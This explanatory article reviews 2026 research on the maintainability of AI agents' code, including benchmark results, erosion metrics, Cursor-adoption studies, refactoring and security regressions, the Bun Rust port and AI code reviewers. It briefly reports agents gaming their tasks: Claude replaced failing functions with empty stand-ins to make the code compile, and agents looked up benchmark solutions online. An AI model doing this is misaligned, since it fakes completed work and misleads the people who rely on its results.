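In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set, 34.3% on the hardest 100 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% on the hardest 50. Cognition later reported that Claude Sonnet 5 had a score of 53.8% on the full set and a pass rate (the share of attempts that cleared every blocker) of 57.6%. If both figures come from the same runs, its passing patches earned about 93% of the available marks on average, and failed blockers accounted for nearly all the marks it lost.

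These scores show that models from 2026 still often failed to meet maintainers' requirements on difficult tasks. They do not show how often tests miss poor structure, because blockers include correctness and a patch may score zero simply because it didn't work. The scores also can't extend METR's trend, because Lu and colleagues selected the tasks for difficulty and report no score for human patches to compare with METR's 68%. They say that a maintainer would approve any patch that meets the criteria, but this is the developers' own claim, and they keep the benchmark's tasks private.

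Cognition has also revised the benchmark since June. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* says that the revised version gives zero to runs in which an agent looked up the solution online, and that Cognition's public leaderboard has since moved to version 2.0. Scores from different versions should not be treated as one series.

One of the tasks isolates structure better than any of the totals. It concerns a C++ project that printed warnings from many places in its code. The agent had to create one function, `LOG_WARNING`, and use it for every warning. Some warnings run over several lines, and Claude Opus 4.8 consistently handled them in the second of these two ways, simplified here:

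```cpp
// The maintainer's way
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n"
              << "Second line\n";

// The model's way
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n";
std::cerr << "Second line\n";
```

Both versions print the same text in the same place, because `LOG_WARNING` currently writes to `std::cerr`, the program's standard channel for errors. No test of the output could distinguish them, but the maintainer required the first version before merging. If the project later changes `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, the model's version will send only the first line of each long warning to the file and still print the rest on the screen.

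## What happens when agents keep extending their own code

A benchmark that grades one patch per task doesn't include the later change that would expose the weaker version of the warning code, so the worse design doesn't lower the agent's score. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) instead has the agent make a series of changes to the same program, each in the code it wrote earlier.

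### How SlopCodeBench works

In each of the benchmark's 36 problems, an agent builds a program such as a password manager, a backup tool or a LaTeX-to-Markdown converter. Each problem has three to eight checkpoints, 196 in total. (The first version had 20 problems and 93 checkpoints, so older figures differ.) Each checkpoint is a written specification for a set of features. The agent starts the first one in an empty folder. At every later checkpoint, it receives the new specification and its own earlier code, but not the conversation in which it wrote that code, so it has to work out its own design from the files.

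The specifications describe only what a user or another program can observe, such as the commands the program accepts and the output it prints. They don't name any function or class that the agent must write. The agent can't see the tests or get feedback from them, because they can contain hints about a design. This differs greatly from SWE-bench, where the agent works inside a structure that human maintainers chose.

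Four groups of tests grade each checkpoint:

- Core tests check the features that the specification states or shows.
- Error tests check how the program handles failures.
- Functionality tests check the remaining behaviour exhaustively.
- Regression tests repeat all the tests from earlier checkpoints.

A strict solve requires a pass on every test. An isolated solve requires a pass on all but the regression tests, and a core solve requires only the core tests. The strict standard is severe because a bug introduced at the second checkpoint and never fixed prevents a strict solve at every later checkpoint.

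Orlanski and colleagues wrote the problems by hand and dropped any that leading agents could solve in one go, so low scores partly reflect this selection. They ran 15 models on Python problems only, mostly in tools made by the models' developers, such as Claude Code and Codex. In the standard prompt, they told the agent to implement the specification and keep a list of the software its code depended on, but did not mention quality.

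### A search tool in five checkpoints

One problem is to build a command-line tool that searches source code. At the first checkpoint, the tool takes a folder and a list of rules and prints every match in the folder's Python files. A rule is either exact text, such as `TODO:`, or a regular expression, which describes a text pattern.

The second checkpoint adds JavaScript and C++, and the third adds patterns with placeholders. The pattern `$X == $X`, for example, should find every comparison of an expression with itself, which is usually a mistake. To match such patterns, the tool has to know where each expression begins and ends, so it can no longer treat a file as plain text. The fourth checkpoint adds automatic fixes and rules that select elements of the parsed code, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java.

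An agent could begin in either of these ways, simplified here:

```python
# Python written into the search
if path.endswith(".py"):
    search(path, "python")

# Languages kept in a table
LANGUAGES = {".py": "python"}
language = LANGUAGES.get(suffix(path))
if language:
    search(path, language)
```

Both versions work at the first checkpoint, and the one without a table is shorter. The agent can't know that more languages are coming, so starting without a table is defensible. At the second checkpoint, the need for a table is clear, and the agent is free to reorganise its code. Orlanski and colleagues show a solution in which the agent kept adding branches instead. By the fifth checkpoint, one function had grown to 117 lines and held most of the program's decisions.

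### Measuring erosion and verbosity

The structural erosion score is meant to capture this kind of growth. It starts from cyclomatic complexity, or CC, which counts the independent paths through a function and is roughly one more than the number of points where the code can branch. The car-park function `fee_rule` has a complexity of 1 and `fee_table`, with six conditions, has 7. Each function f then gets a mass, where SLOC is its number of lines of source code:

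mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

The square root keeps length from outweighing complexity. Erosion is the share of the total mass that sits in highly complex functions:

erosion = mass of all functions with CC above 10 / mass of all functions

Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 26 and 100 lines, and ten functions that each have a complexity of 4 and 16 lines. The large function has a mass of 26 × 10 = 260, and each small one has a mass of 4 × 4 = 16. The total mass is 420, so erosion is 260/420, or 0.62.

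Now a programmer splits the large function into five, each with a complexity of 6 and 25 lines, without changing what the program does. Each new function has a mass of 30 and none exceeds the cutoff, so erosion drops to 0. The code still has the same 25 branch points, with five in each function. Erosion measures how concentrated the complexity is, so a program with a great deal of complexity can still score 0.

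The cutoff can also make the score jump. If `fee_table` were a whole program, its erosion would be 0 in the six-hour version and 1 in the 24-hour version, where its complexity reaches 25, even though the design is equally poor in both.

Verbosity is simpler:

verbosity = lines that are duplicated or match a redundancy rule / all lines

The 137 redundancy rules match patterns such as a variable that the code uses only once. A line that is both duplicated and redundant counts once. If a 200-line program has 40 duplicated lines and 20 redundant ones, with 10 lines in both groups, its verbosity is 50/200, or 0.25.

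A program called `forge` shows how erosion builds up. At the first checkpoint, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a main function of 38 lines with a complexity of 13, using a standard Python library to read the user's options. By the eighth and last checkpoint, the function had 240 lines and a complexity of 92, and its mass had risen from about 80 to about 1,425. The agent had replaced the library with its own loop, which had separate branches for the two ways of writing each of seven options, such as `--role admin` and `--role=admin`. The branches were nearly identical, but the agent never moved the shared logic into a helper function.

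### What the agents produced

No model solved every checkpoint of any problem. GPT-5.5 had the highest strict solve rate, 14.8% (29 of the 196 checkpoints). Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest core solve rate, 67.3%.

Erosion rose between the start and end of a problem in 77% of runs, and verbosity rose in 75.5%. The average number of functions per program with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. Nearly all the growth in verbosity came from duplication, which increased by 96%, while the density of redundant patterns barely changed. The agents were apparently copying their existing code more as the programs grew.

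Some decline is normal in any program that people keep extending. For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python projects and sampled up to 30 commits (saved changes) from the history of each.

| Measure | Human projects | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Average verbosity | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| Histories in which erosion rose | 53% | 77% |
| Histories in which verbosity rose | 68% | 75.5% |
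| Typical rise in erosion per step | 0.005 | 0.026 |
| Typical rise in verbosity per step | 0.002 | 0.014 |

The averages are the most useful part of this comparison. The speeds are harder to interpret because an agent's step is a whole set of new features, while a human project's step is the interval between two sampled commits. The histories also show that human code usually becomes more verbose, in nearly as many cases as agent code does.

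Program size may account for some of the difference in erosion. The function with a mass of 260 gave a small program a score of 0.62, but among a hundred small functions it would give a score of 0.14. Agents' programs are new, and many are probably much smaller than an established library. However, hobby projects with fewer than 100 stars on GitHub averaged 0.33 and the most popular projects 0.37, so there is no sign that large, well-known projects lower the human average.

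High verbosity isn't always a fault. Hugging Face's widely used `transformers` library, which keeps a separate implementation for each family of AI models, has one of the highest scores among the human projects, at 0.45.

### Similar test results from differently built code

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had almost the same core solve rates, 65.8% and 66.8%, a difference of two checkpoints. Their erosion scores were far apart, at 0.76 and 0.49, which the core results alone gave no reason to expect.

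On the stricter tests, though, GPT-5.5 had 29 solves and Opus 4.7 had 16, so their programs did not behave equally well overall. Comparing one model with itself under different instructions removes some of the other differences between models.

Orlanski and colleagues tried an "anti-slop" prompt on three OpenAI models. It told the agent to avoid very large functions, long chains of conditions, deep nesting and unnecessary defensive checks, and to group related functions into files.

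| Model and prompt | Strict solves | Core solves | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, standard | 11.2% | 60.7% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, anti-slop | 11.2% | 57.1% | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.4, standard | 10.7% | 62.8% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.4, anti-slop | 9.2% | 61.2% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.5, standard | 14.8% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.5, anti-slop | 9.2% | 63.3% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

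Structure can evidently change a lot while test results change little. GPT-5.5's erosion fell by more than half, from 0.49 to 0.21, while its core solve rate changed by only 3.6 points. GPT-5.3-Codex had 22 strict solves under both prompts, yet its erosion fell by a third. A different prompt, which asked for a plan first and a cleanup afterwards, left GPT-5.5 with one more core solve than before and an erosion score of 0.29.

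With the anti-slop prompt, GPT-5.5 lost 11 of its 29 strict solves, which matters more to a user than a better erosion score. The instruction to leave out defensive checks may have led the agent to handle fewer errors, but the study did not test this explanation. Chance may also have contributed, since the study used one run per prompt and an early bug can prevent several strict solves in a row. The number of problems in which GPT-5.5 had at least one strict solve fell by less, from 18 to 14.

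With the prompts, the agents' code started out cleaner, but in most cases it then deteriorated at about the same rate as without them. Only GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt produced code whose quality improved from start to finish. Both prompts raised the cost per checkpoint, by 12.1% on average.

Newer models have made little progress on strict solves. Snorkel AI, which helped fund the benchmark, has a leaderboard on its *Software Engineering* page that includes several models released since May 2026. GPT-6 Astra has the highest strict solve rate among the leading entries, at 16.3%, and solved three more checkpoints than GPT-5.5. Astra's verbosity in that run was 0.16, below the human average of 0.19, but its erosion was 0.56, well above the human average.

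The leaderboard also compares Claude Opus 5.5 at two levels of reasoning effort, a comparison that doesn't depend on a quality prompt. At medium effort, the model had a core solve rate of 74.0% and an erosion score of 0.70. At extra-high effort, its core solve rate was 71.9% and its erosion score was 0.50. The extra-high setting produced cleaner code, but it cost about four times as much per checkpoint ($4.17, compared with $0.99) and had slightly fewer strict solves.

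### Whether a lower score means better code

All of these comparisons depend on the erosion score, and the worked example shows that the score is easy to lower. An agent told to avoid very large functions can lower it by splitting them into smaller ones.

*Metrics-in-the-Loop* (2026) examines how agents respond to feedback on code complexity. On SlopCodeBench problems, a reminder alone lowered the paper's erosion measure by 0.13 to 0.38. To find out how much of the feedback's effect came from splitting functions into smaller ones, the study merged eligible functions that were called from only one place back into their callers, in both groups it compared. For three models, this left only 8–18% of the difference in erosion on SlopCodeBench, so more than four fifths of the improvement had come from splitting functions.

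The improvement still has some value. A well-named function can help a reader even if the program calls it only once, and the same three models also produced less verbose code. But much of the reduction in erosion came from arranging the same decisions differently, so GPT-5.5's erosion score of 0.21 doesn't show that its code is more than twice as easy to change.

Other measures of structure don't always agree with erosion. *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* (2026) compares two architectures as agents make a series of changes, and SlopCodeBench's erosion score leaned in the opposite direction from the study's main result. The study also found that a prompt's effect on structure depended on the architecture being changed.

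*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from a different measure. Agents must make an older version of a real Python project behave like a newer one, with the two versions on average 233 days and 71 commits apart. One agent reads the failing tests and writes requirements, a second changes the code, and the cycle repeats up to 20 times. The paper covers 100 tasks, while the published release used in *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026) has 226.

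Chen and colleagues compared the agents' code with the human version on the tasks that the agents solved. Fifteen of the 20 models did better than the humans on Pylint, a tool that checks conventions such as names and line lengths. All 20 did worse on the Maintainability Index, which accounts for properties such as complexity. Code that looks tidy and passes the tests can still be more complicated than it needs to be. The comparison is somewhat unequal because the human version came from months of development and may include restructuring that no test required.

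Asking an agent to tidy up its code afterwards may not help much. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) examines what agents do when a user repeatedly asks them to refactor, or restructure code without changing its behaviour. Only 7.2–20.6% of the changes, depending on the model, were recognisable refactoring operations such as renaming, moving or extracting code. The agents added more code than they removed and sometimes reversed their own earlier edits. The user kept asking without clear evidence that the design needed work, so one specific request might well do better.

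### Does erosion make later changes fail?

SlopCodeBench does not establish that eroded code makes the next change harder, which is the argument against such code. Between the start and the end of a problem, erosion rose, the core solve rate fell from 64.6% to 35.5%, and the cost per checkpoint more than doubled. But the later checkpoints may be harder in themselves. For example, matching code patterns in a parsed program is more difficult than searching for a piece of text, however good the existing code is. The decline was also uneven, with the pass rate for the functionality tests falling by only five points, from 62.7% to 57.7%. It is not obvious why bad structure would have affected those tests so little.

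A more direct check is to see whether erosion at one checkpoint predicts what happens at the next. Orlanski and colleagues report these correlations, on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Property of the code | Correlation with next pass rate | Correlation with next cost |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion | −0.018 | 0.167 |
| Highest complexity of any function | −0.117 | 0.356 |
| Lines of code | −0.212 | 0.502 |

Erosion had almost no relationship with the next pass rate, and changing the cutoff or the weight given to length didn't change this. This is surprising because erosion tends to rise and solve rates tend to fall over a run, which could produce a negative correlation even if erosion did no harm. Program length predicted both failure and cost better than erosion did.

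Correlations can still miss a real effect, so experiments that keep the task the same and change the starting code are more informative. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark first called EvoClaw, divides the histories of seven open-source projects into 98 development goals, or milestones. The agent starts each milestone from the project's real code in one condition and builds on its own earlier work in the other.

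Agents scored above 80% when they started from the real code, but the best model scored only 38% when it had to build on its own code. On scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. The milestones were the same in both conditions, so their difficulty can't explain the drop.

These scores are harmonic means, like F1, rather than pass rates. They combine the share of new-feature tests that the agent gets to pass with a measure that falls when it breaks tests for existing behaviour. An average milestone has about 17 tests for new features and 6,218 for existing behaviour. An agent that passed all 17 new tests but broke 17 old ones, about 0.3% of them, would score about 68%.

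That makes the score very sensitive to old bugs, and bugs seem to be the main problem. Deng and colleagues found that agents kept adding features at a fairly steady pace, but their bugs accumulated and affected the milestones that depended on the broken code. Most models tested in SWE-CI also broke at least one previously passing test in more than three-quarters of the tasks. An agent that builds on its own code inherits both the bugs and the structure of that code, and neither benchmark separates their effects.

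*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compares how well a model completes the same task on agent-written and human-written code. The researchers took 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, and removed the code inside the functions relevant to each task. An agent then rewrote the functions, and the researchers kept its version only if it passed all the tests of existing behaviour and did not already solve the original task. The same model then attempted the original task twice, once on the rewritten code and once on the human code.

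The agents solved fewer tasks on agent-written code than on human-written code in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest drop was 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-bench Pro. In 454 cases, only one of the two attempts succeeded, and in 64.3% of these (about 292) it was the attempt on human code. Luck alone should have split these cases about evenly. The four models often worked on the same tasks, so the cases are not fully independent, but the imbalance is too large to dismiss.

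Patel and colleagues found that when the agent's rewrite had changed how the code checked its inputs or handled errors, the odds that only the attempt on human code succeeded were 1.83 times as high as when it had not (95% range 1.15 to 2.92). In one typical case, the agent's code used an empty default value without warning where the human code would have reported an error. They also compared the human and rewritten code on four standard measures of complexity and length, and none of these predicted which attempt would succeed.

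The existing tests had missed this difference in external behaviour, so passing them did not show that the two versions were equivalent. The experiment is therefore better evidence of gaps in the tests than of harm from poor structure. However, a language model that examined the failures could trace only about a fifth of them to such a difference. The human code may also have had an advantage unrelated to quality, since its developers wrote the grading tests to fit it and the models may have seen it in training.

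*Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) comes closest to comparing an agent that starts from clean code with one that starts from eroded code. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 33 tasks across matched pairs of codebases built to differ in cleanliness, and hidden tests checked the results. The agent was equally successful on both versions, but on the cleaner code it used 7–8% fewer tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) and revisited files about 34% less often.

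This fits SlopCodeBench, where erosion correlated weakly with the cost of the next checkpoint and almost not at all with its success. For a single task, poor structure seems to make an agent's work somewhat more expensive without making it fail. Thirty-three tasks are too few to rule out a modest effect on success, and they can't show what happens after many changes in a row. A stronger test would have an agent complete the last checkpoints of a SlopCodeBench problem twice, once starting from an eroded solution and once from a restructured copy with the same behaviour.

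## AI-written code after it is merged and revised

In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) examined 1,210 merged pull requests in which coding agents had fixed bugs in open-source Python projects.

### Problems in merged bug fixes

The researchers used SonarQube, a static-analysis tool, which looks for problems in source code without running it. They scanned each project just before and just after a merge and counted the new problems. Of the 1,210 pull requests, 190 (about 16%) introduced at least one new problem, for a total of 1,190.

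About 89% of these were code smells, SonarQube's term for code that may work but is harder to maintain. The most common were repeated text strings, overly complicated functions, and unused parameters. Another 7% were security hotspots, places where a person should check for a security problem such as weak encryption.

Only 48 were bugs, but SonarQube put 41 of them in its most severe category. Nearly half were calls that gave a function the wrong number of arguments, which normally stops a Python program with an error. Unless these were false positives, the projects' passing tests probably never ran those lines.

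| Agent | Pull requests | Share with a new problem | New problems | Most in one pull request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 949 | 13.2% | 456 | 30 |
| Copilot | 106 | 20.8% | 235 | 94 |
| Devin | 100 | 26.0% | 99 | 22 |
| Cursor | 40 | 22.5% | 331 | 233 |
| Claude Code | 15 | 53.3% | 69 | 35 |

These figures are a poor basis for judging the agents, because one pull request accounts for 233 of Cursor's 331 problems, and Claude Code's 53.3% is only eight of 15 pull requests.

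Larger changes also have more room for problems. When Cynthia and colleagues counted problems per thousand changed lines, the differences between agents were no longer statistically significant, although Cursor's median was still higher. Most pull requests from four of the five agents had no problems, so those agents' medians would be zero if every pull request were counted. The published medians seem to cover only pull requests with at least one problem. If so, adjusting for size doesn't explain why 26% of Devin's pull requests had a problem and 13% of Codex's did.

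The study has no matching set of human pull requests, so the 16% can't show whether agents do worse than people. It also stops at the merge, before anyone has had to work with the new code.

### Projects that adopted Cursor

He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, followed 806 open-source projects before and after they adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in coding agent. They dated each adoption by the first commit that touched a Cursor configuration file. Most adoptions fell between August 2024 and March 2025, and the data run to August 2025.

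To separate Cursor's effect from ordinary growth, the researchers used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in similar projects that did not adopt the tool. Suppose an adopter's complexity score rises from 100 to 150, while similar projects go from 100 to 110. The estimated effect is then 40 points instead of 50. The comparison group had 1,380 projects, matched to the adopters on programming language, age and recent activity.

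In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but the gain disappeared after the second month. Averaged over the whole period, they added 28.6% more lines, while the number of commits did not change significantly.

After adoption, static-analysis warnings rose by 30.3% on average and complexity by 41.6%, and both stayed higher in the following months. (The paper's discussion section gives the rise in complexity as about 25%, which doesn't match its results table.) The share of duplicated lines did not change significantly.

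Since a larger codebase naturally contains more warnings and more branches, He and colleagues fitted a second model that accounted for each project's size, speed and previous month's score. In that model, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, which suggests that the extra warnings came mostly from the extra code. Complexity was still 9% higher. Because the model takes the previous month's complexity as given, the 9% is an immediate effect that could build up over several months, not a correction of the 41.6%.

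The researchers also tested whether worse code slowed the projects down later. By their published coefficient, a project whose complexity doubles adds 39% fewer lines the next month (2^−0.718 ≈ 0.61). The paper's text gives the drop as 64.5%, which doesn't follow from the coefficient. The effect is large, but it can't explain why the early speedup ended. Complexity would have had to increase about threefold to cancel the gain from Cursor, and it rose by far less. The researchers think many developers probably got frustrated and used the tool less. Speed did stay higher in months when somebody edited the Cursor configuration, although those may have been busy months anyway.

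A study from January 2026 comes close to a replication. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* applies the same estimation method to coding agents that work more independently than an editor does. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) separates projects where an agent was the first AI tool from those that had already used an AI editor:

| Change after adopting an agent | Agent was the first AI tool | AI editor came first |
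|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36% | +3% (not significant) |
| Lines added | +77% | −6% (not significant) |
| Complexity | +35% | +43% |

The rise in complexity is close to the one He and colleagues found. In the second group, complexity rose without a clear increase in the amount of code written, which suggests that volume isn't the whole explanation. But the true change in lines added could plausibly be anything from a 35% fall to a 36% rise.

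Projects may be able to avoid some of the loss of quality by keeping written instructions for their AI tools in the codebase. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) links this practice to a smaller loss. Every adopter in the Cursor study had committed a configuration file with such instructions, so projects without one might have fared worse.

### What adoption data cannot show about cause

An estimate like the 41.6% is causal only if, without Cursor, the adopters would have changed in the same way as the comparison projects. He and colleagues checked that the two groups had followed similar paths in the months before adoption. But that check would not detect a team that started using Cursor because it was beginning a large new feature that month. The feature alone would bring a burst of new lines and a lasting rise in complexity.

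That explanation is less likely because the rise in warnings and complexity was larger in projects where the people who edited the Cursor files had also made at least 80% of the commits. Still, teams that rely heavily on Cursor may differ from other teams in ways that don't appear in any public record.

The configuration file shows that somebody set up Cursor, but not which lines it wrote. At least some projects in both groups probably used other AI tools too, and 382 of the 806 adopters had files suggesting this. The study therefore estimates the effect of adding Cursor to whatever a team already used, which may be quite different from the effect of using AI at all. Half the adopters had three contributors or fewer, so the results may not apply to companies with mandatory review.

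### Revisions that pass the tests

Experiments can start from known code and change nothing except the instructions to the model. They can then show damage that the tests miss. Suppose `fee_rule` began with a check:

```python
def fee_rule(hours):
    if hours < 1:
        raise ValueError("stay too short")
    return 4 + 2 * (hours - 1)
```

An agent asked to simplify this function might delete the check. All six car-park tests would still pass, because they cover only stays of one to six hours. But if a faulty ticket machine sent a stay of 0 hours, the function would charge 2 instead of reporting an error.

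Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, measured how often LLMs change a program's behavior when they refactor it. They asked six models, including GPT-4o, to simplify or speed up short Python programs from three benchmarks. They then used differential fuzzing, which runs the old and new versions on the same generated inputs and compares the outputs. They counted a rewrite as changing the program's behavior if even one output differed across 1,000 or 2,000 inputs.

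Of the 3,538 rewrites that ran properly, 933 (26%) behaved differently from the original code. The rate ranged from 19% for GPT-4o to 35% for Codestral, and was about the same for rewrites meant to simplify the code as for those meant to speed it up. The benchmarks' own tests missed 202 of the 933.

A programmer who has just seen a rewrite pass its tests needs to know how often passing rewrites have changed what the program does. About 7% had (202 of 2,807), assuming that every rewrite that kept the program's behaviour passed. More tests did not clearly help, since the tests missed about 22% of the changed rewrites both in a benchmark with 21 tests per program and in one with three. Many of the 21 tests probably exercise the same parts of the program.

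These rates don't apply directly to current agents, since the models were older and mostly small. A difference on one unusual input also may not matter. The method is useful whenever a trusted old version exists, because that version supplies the expected results and nobody has to write them. *DIFUZZI* (2026) makes the method available as a public tool.

Security checks are especially easy to lose in revision, because a program works normally without them until somebody attacks it. Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, gave GPT-4o ten C and Java samples that scanners and experts had found free of vulnerabilities. The model revised each one ten times, with no human edits in between. The samples averaged 2.1 vulnerabilities each in the first round and 6.2 in the last three.

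The number of vulnerabilities varied widely with the instructions. Requests for new features led to 158 vulnerabilities, requests for speed to 124, vague requests to "improve" the code to 67, and requests for better security to 38. In one case, the model removed the bounds checks from a memory function when asked for speed, and by the seventh round the code could use memory it had already released. The paper's headline figure is a 37.6% rise in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds, but the original samples had none, so the starting point is unclear. The study also doesn't establish whether the later versions still worked, so it can't show how many of these faults a test suite would have missed.

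A later experiment is more informative on that point because each program came with 5 to 20 tests. In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-Nano revised small Python and Java programs for ten rounds under different rules for accepting a revision. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.5, then counted security weaknesses, such as missing checks, in the first and last versions.

| Rule for accepting a revision | Share of programs with more weaknesses at the end |
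|---|---|
| Accept everything | 12.5% |
| No new warnings from a security scanner | 20.8% |
| All tests pass | 22.9% |
| Both of these conditions | 12.5% |
| Tests, scanner, a size limit and protected security code | 2.1% |

It is clear that requiring the tests to pass did not prevent the damage, but much less certain that the requirement made things worse. The percentages correspond to 12 and 22 of 96 series of revisions, a difference that chance could produce, and the two conditions together did no worse than accepting everything. The total amount of changed code was almost the same with the scanner as with no rule, which doesn't support the researchers' suggestion that a clean scan encourages the model to attempt larger changes.

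The approach in the last row of the table did help. The system listed functions and checks that mattered for security, and rejected any revision that removed them without an approved replacement. In one example, a user asked the model to simplify some code, and the model deleted the function `validate_user_input`. The scanner found nothing wrong because the database query that followed was still written safely, but the system caught the deletion using its list.

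Revision does not always make code less secure. When GPT-5-Nano, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 revised the programs without any protection, the number of serious vulnerabilities the scanner found rose in between 4% and 11% of the series. The average number per program barely changed, and it fell slightly for two of the models.

### The Bun port

The most favourable case so far is the port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, supervised up to 64 instances of a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 at a time. The work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so this is a developer's account of its own product.

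Sumner wanted to get rid of bugs in which a program uses memory after releasing it, or never releases it. Zig leaves much of memory management to the programmer, while Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes.

Bun's existing test suite was unusually well suited to testing the Rust version. It is written in TypeScript, so it could run without modification, and its expected answers did not come from the agents that wrote the new code. On Linux it makes about 1.39 million checks in 60,624 tests. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests, and that he verified they were running. When they all passed on every platform, he had strong evidence that the new version behaved like the old one in the cases the suite covers. The evidence about other cases was weaker, because the agents could see these tests and had used them to repair the code.

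Two other instances of Claude reviewed each change, and then another instance applied their corrections. A reviewer typically saw only the changed lines, without the author's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. In one case, the new code passed a block of memory to a library that would free it later, but Rust would already have freed it by then. The code compiled without errors, but the reviewer noticed that the program would use the freed memory and then free it again.

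Sumner also read a lot of the code himself, comparing it with the Zig version, although one person can't read a million new lines closely in 11 days. He had to correct the process several times. When he asked for the code to compile, Claude replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. He then told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it.

By early July the team knew of 19 regressions, meaning things that had worked before the port and no longer did, and had fixed them all. Many came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. One involved an assertion in the program itself, not in a test. In simplified form:

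```rust
// As ported: the release version skips the whole line
debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == expected);

// Safe: the call always runs
let result = insert_stale(file);
debug_assert!(result == expected);
```

The program needs the call to `insert_stale`. Zig always runs it, but the Rust code puts it inside a `debug_assert!` line, which Rust removes entirely from the version that users receive. The developers' debug version therefore worked, but users found that some web pages no longer updated correctly when they edited a file.

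Another regression came from a temporary value that an agent left in place. The value cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that some real projects exceeded but the tests did not.

The new version also fixed 128 bugs present in the last Zig release. For example, building one project 2,000 times in a single process used 6,745 MB of memory in the old version and 609 MB in the new one. Some of these gains came from work after the port, including a better tool for finding memory leaks.

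Nineteen is a small number for a change of this size, but it includes only what people had found in the first eight weeks, when the Rust version was still a preview. The preview already had many users by then, because Anthropic's Claude Code had included it since 17 June. The programmer Simon Willison independently confirmed that Claude Code included it by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in his own copy (Willison, 2026).

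Outside opinion was divided, though much of it was not about the code. Willison praised the process, calling the port "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering". Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, was more critical. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), he recalls that Sumner's early habit of rushing into problems led to "mediocre outcomes in terms of engineering", but this is a judgment of Sumner's past work. The database company Prisma tested the Rust version on memory leaks and a connection failure it had run into with the old version. In a statement that Sumner quotes, Prisma said that the Rust version "handled them perfectly".

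The port is little evidence of whether agents can design software well, because Sumner asked for a close translation. The Rust code largely keeps the structure of the Zig code, and he says that anyone who understands the Zig version will understand the Rust one. About 4% of the Rust code is still in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler can't guarantee that memory is used correctly, and the team plans to reorganise the code gradually. The agents will then have to depart from the original structure, which the reviewers had used as their reference.

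## How many defects AI reviewers find, and how often they are wrong

The reviewers in the Bun port typically saw only the changed lines, but many other AI reviewers are agents with access to the whole project. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) recorded what such agents did with 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects, each with a bug that the project's developers later confirmed.

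### How a review agent works

Each agent received the project as it stood before the change, its history until then, the pull request's title and description, and the change itself. It could search the files and run commands, and nobody told it that there was a bug to find. It then listed its findings in order of severity.

The agents usually began by reading the change and the project's recent history, and they spent about three quarters of their steps opening and searching files. They ran code in only 8% of steps, though this occasionally helped. In one project, Claude Opus 5 built a small program and proved that a library file was missing from the version prepared for release.

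Six leading models usually opened the right file even when they missed the bug. They opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of their runs, commented on that file in 80.2%, and correctly identified the bug in 56.2%.

The last step is filtering. A reviewer that reports every suspicion makes its best findings hard to spot, so the standard prompt included an instruction to report only important ones. When Yang and colleagues asked for a comprehensive list instead, GPT-5.6 Sol named the bug among its first five findings about 5 percentage points more often, at a similar cost. Its average list also grew from about three findings to between four and five, which gives people more to read.

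### Rejecting correct code

A simpler way to test a reviewer is to show it a description and a function and ask whether the function does what the description requires. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, did this with more than 700 short Python exercises from three benchmarks. Each exercise had a correct version and a faulty one, and the models could not run the code.

The five models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two small open models. All are now old. Jin and Chen asked for a verdict alone, for a verdict and an explanation, or for a verdict, an explanation and a corrected version of any function the model rejected. These are the results on MBPP, the largest of the three benchmarks:

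| Model and request | Correct code rejected | Faulty code accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, verdict only | 35.9% | 3.7% |
| GPT-4o, with explanation | 74.1% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, with explanation and fix | 87.9% | about 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, verdict only | 58.5% | 6.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with explanation | 55.7% | 6.9% |
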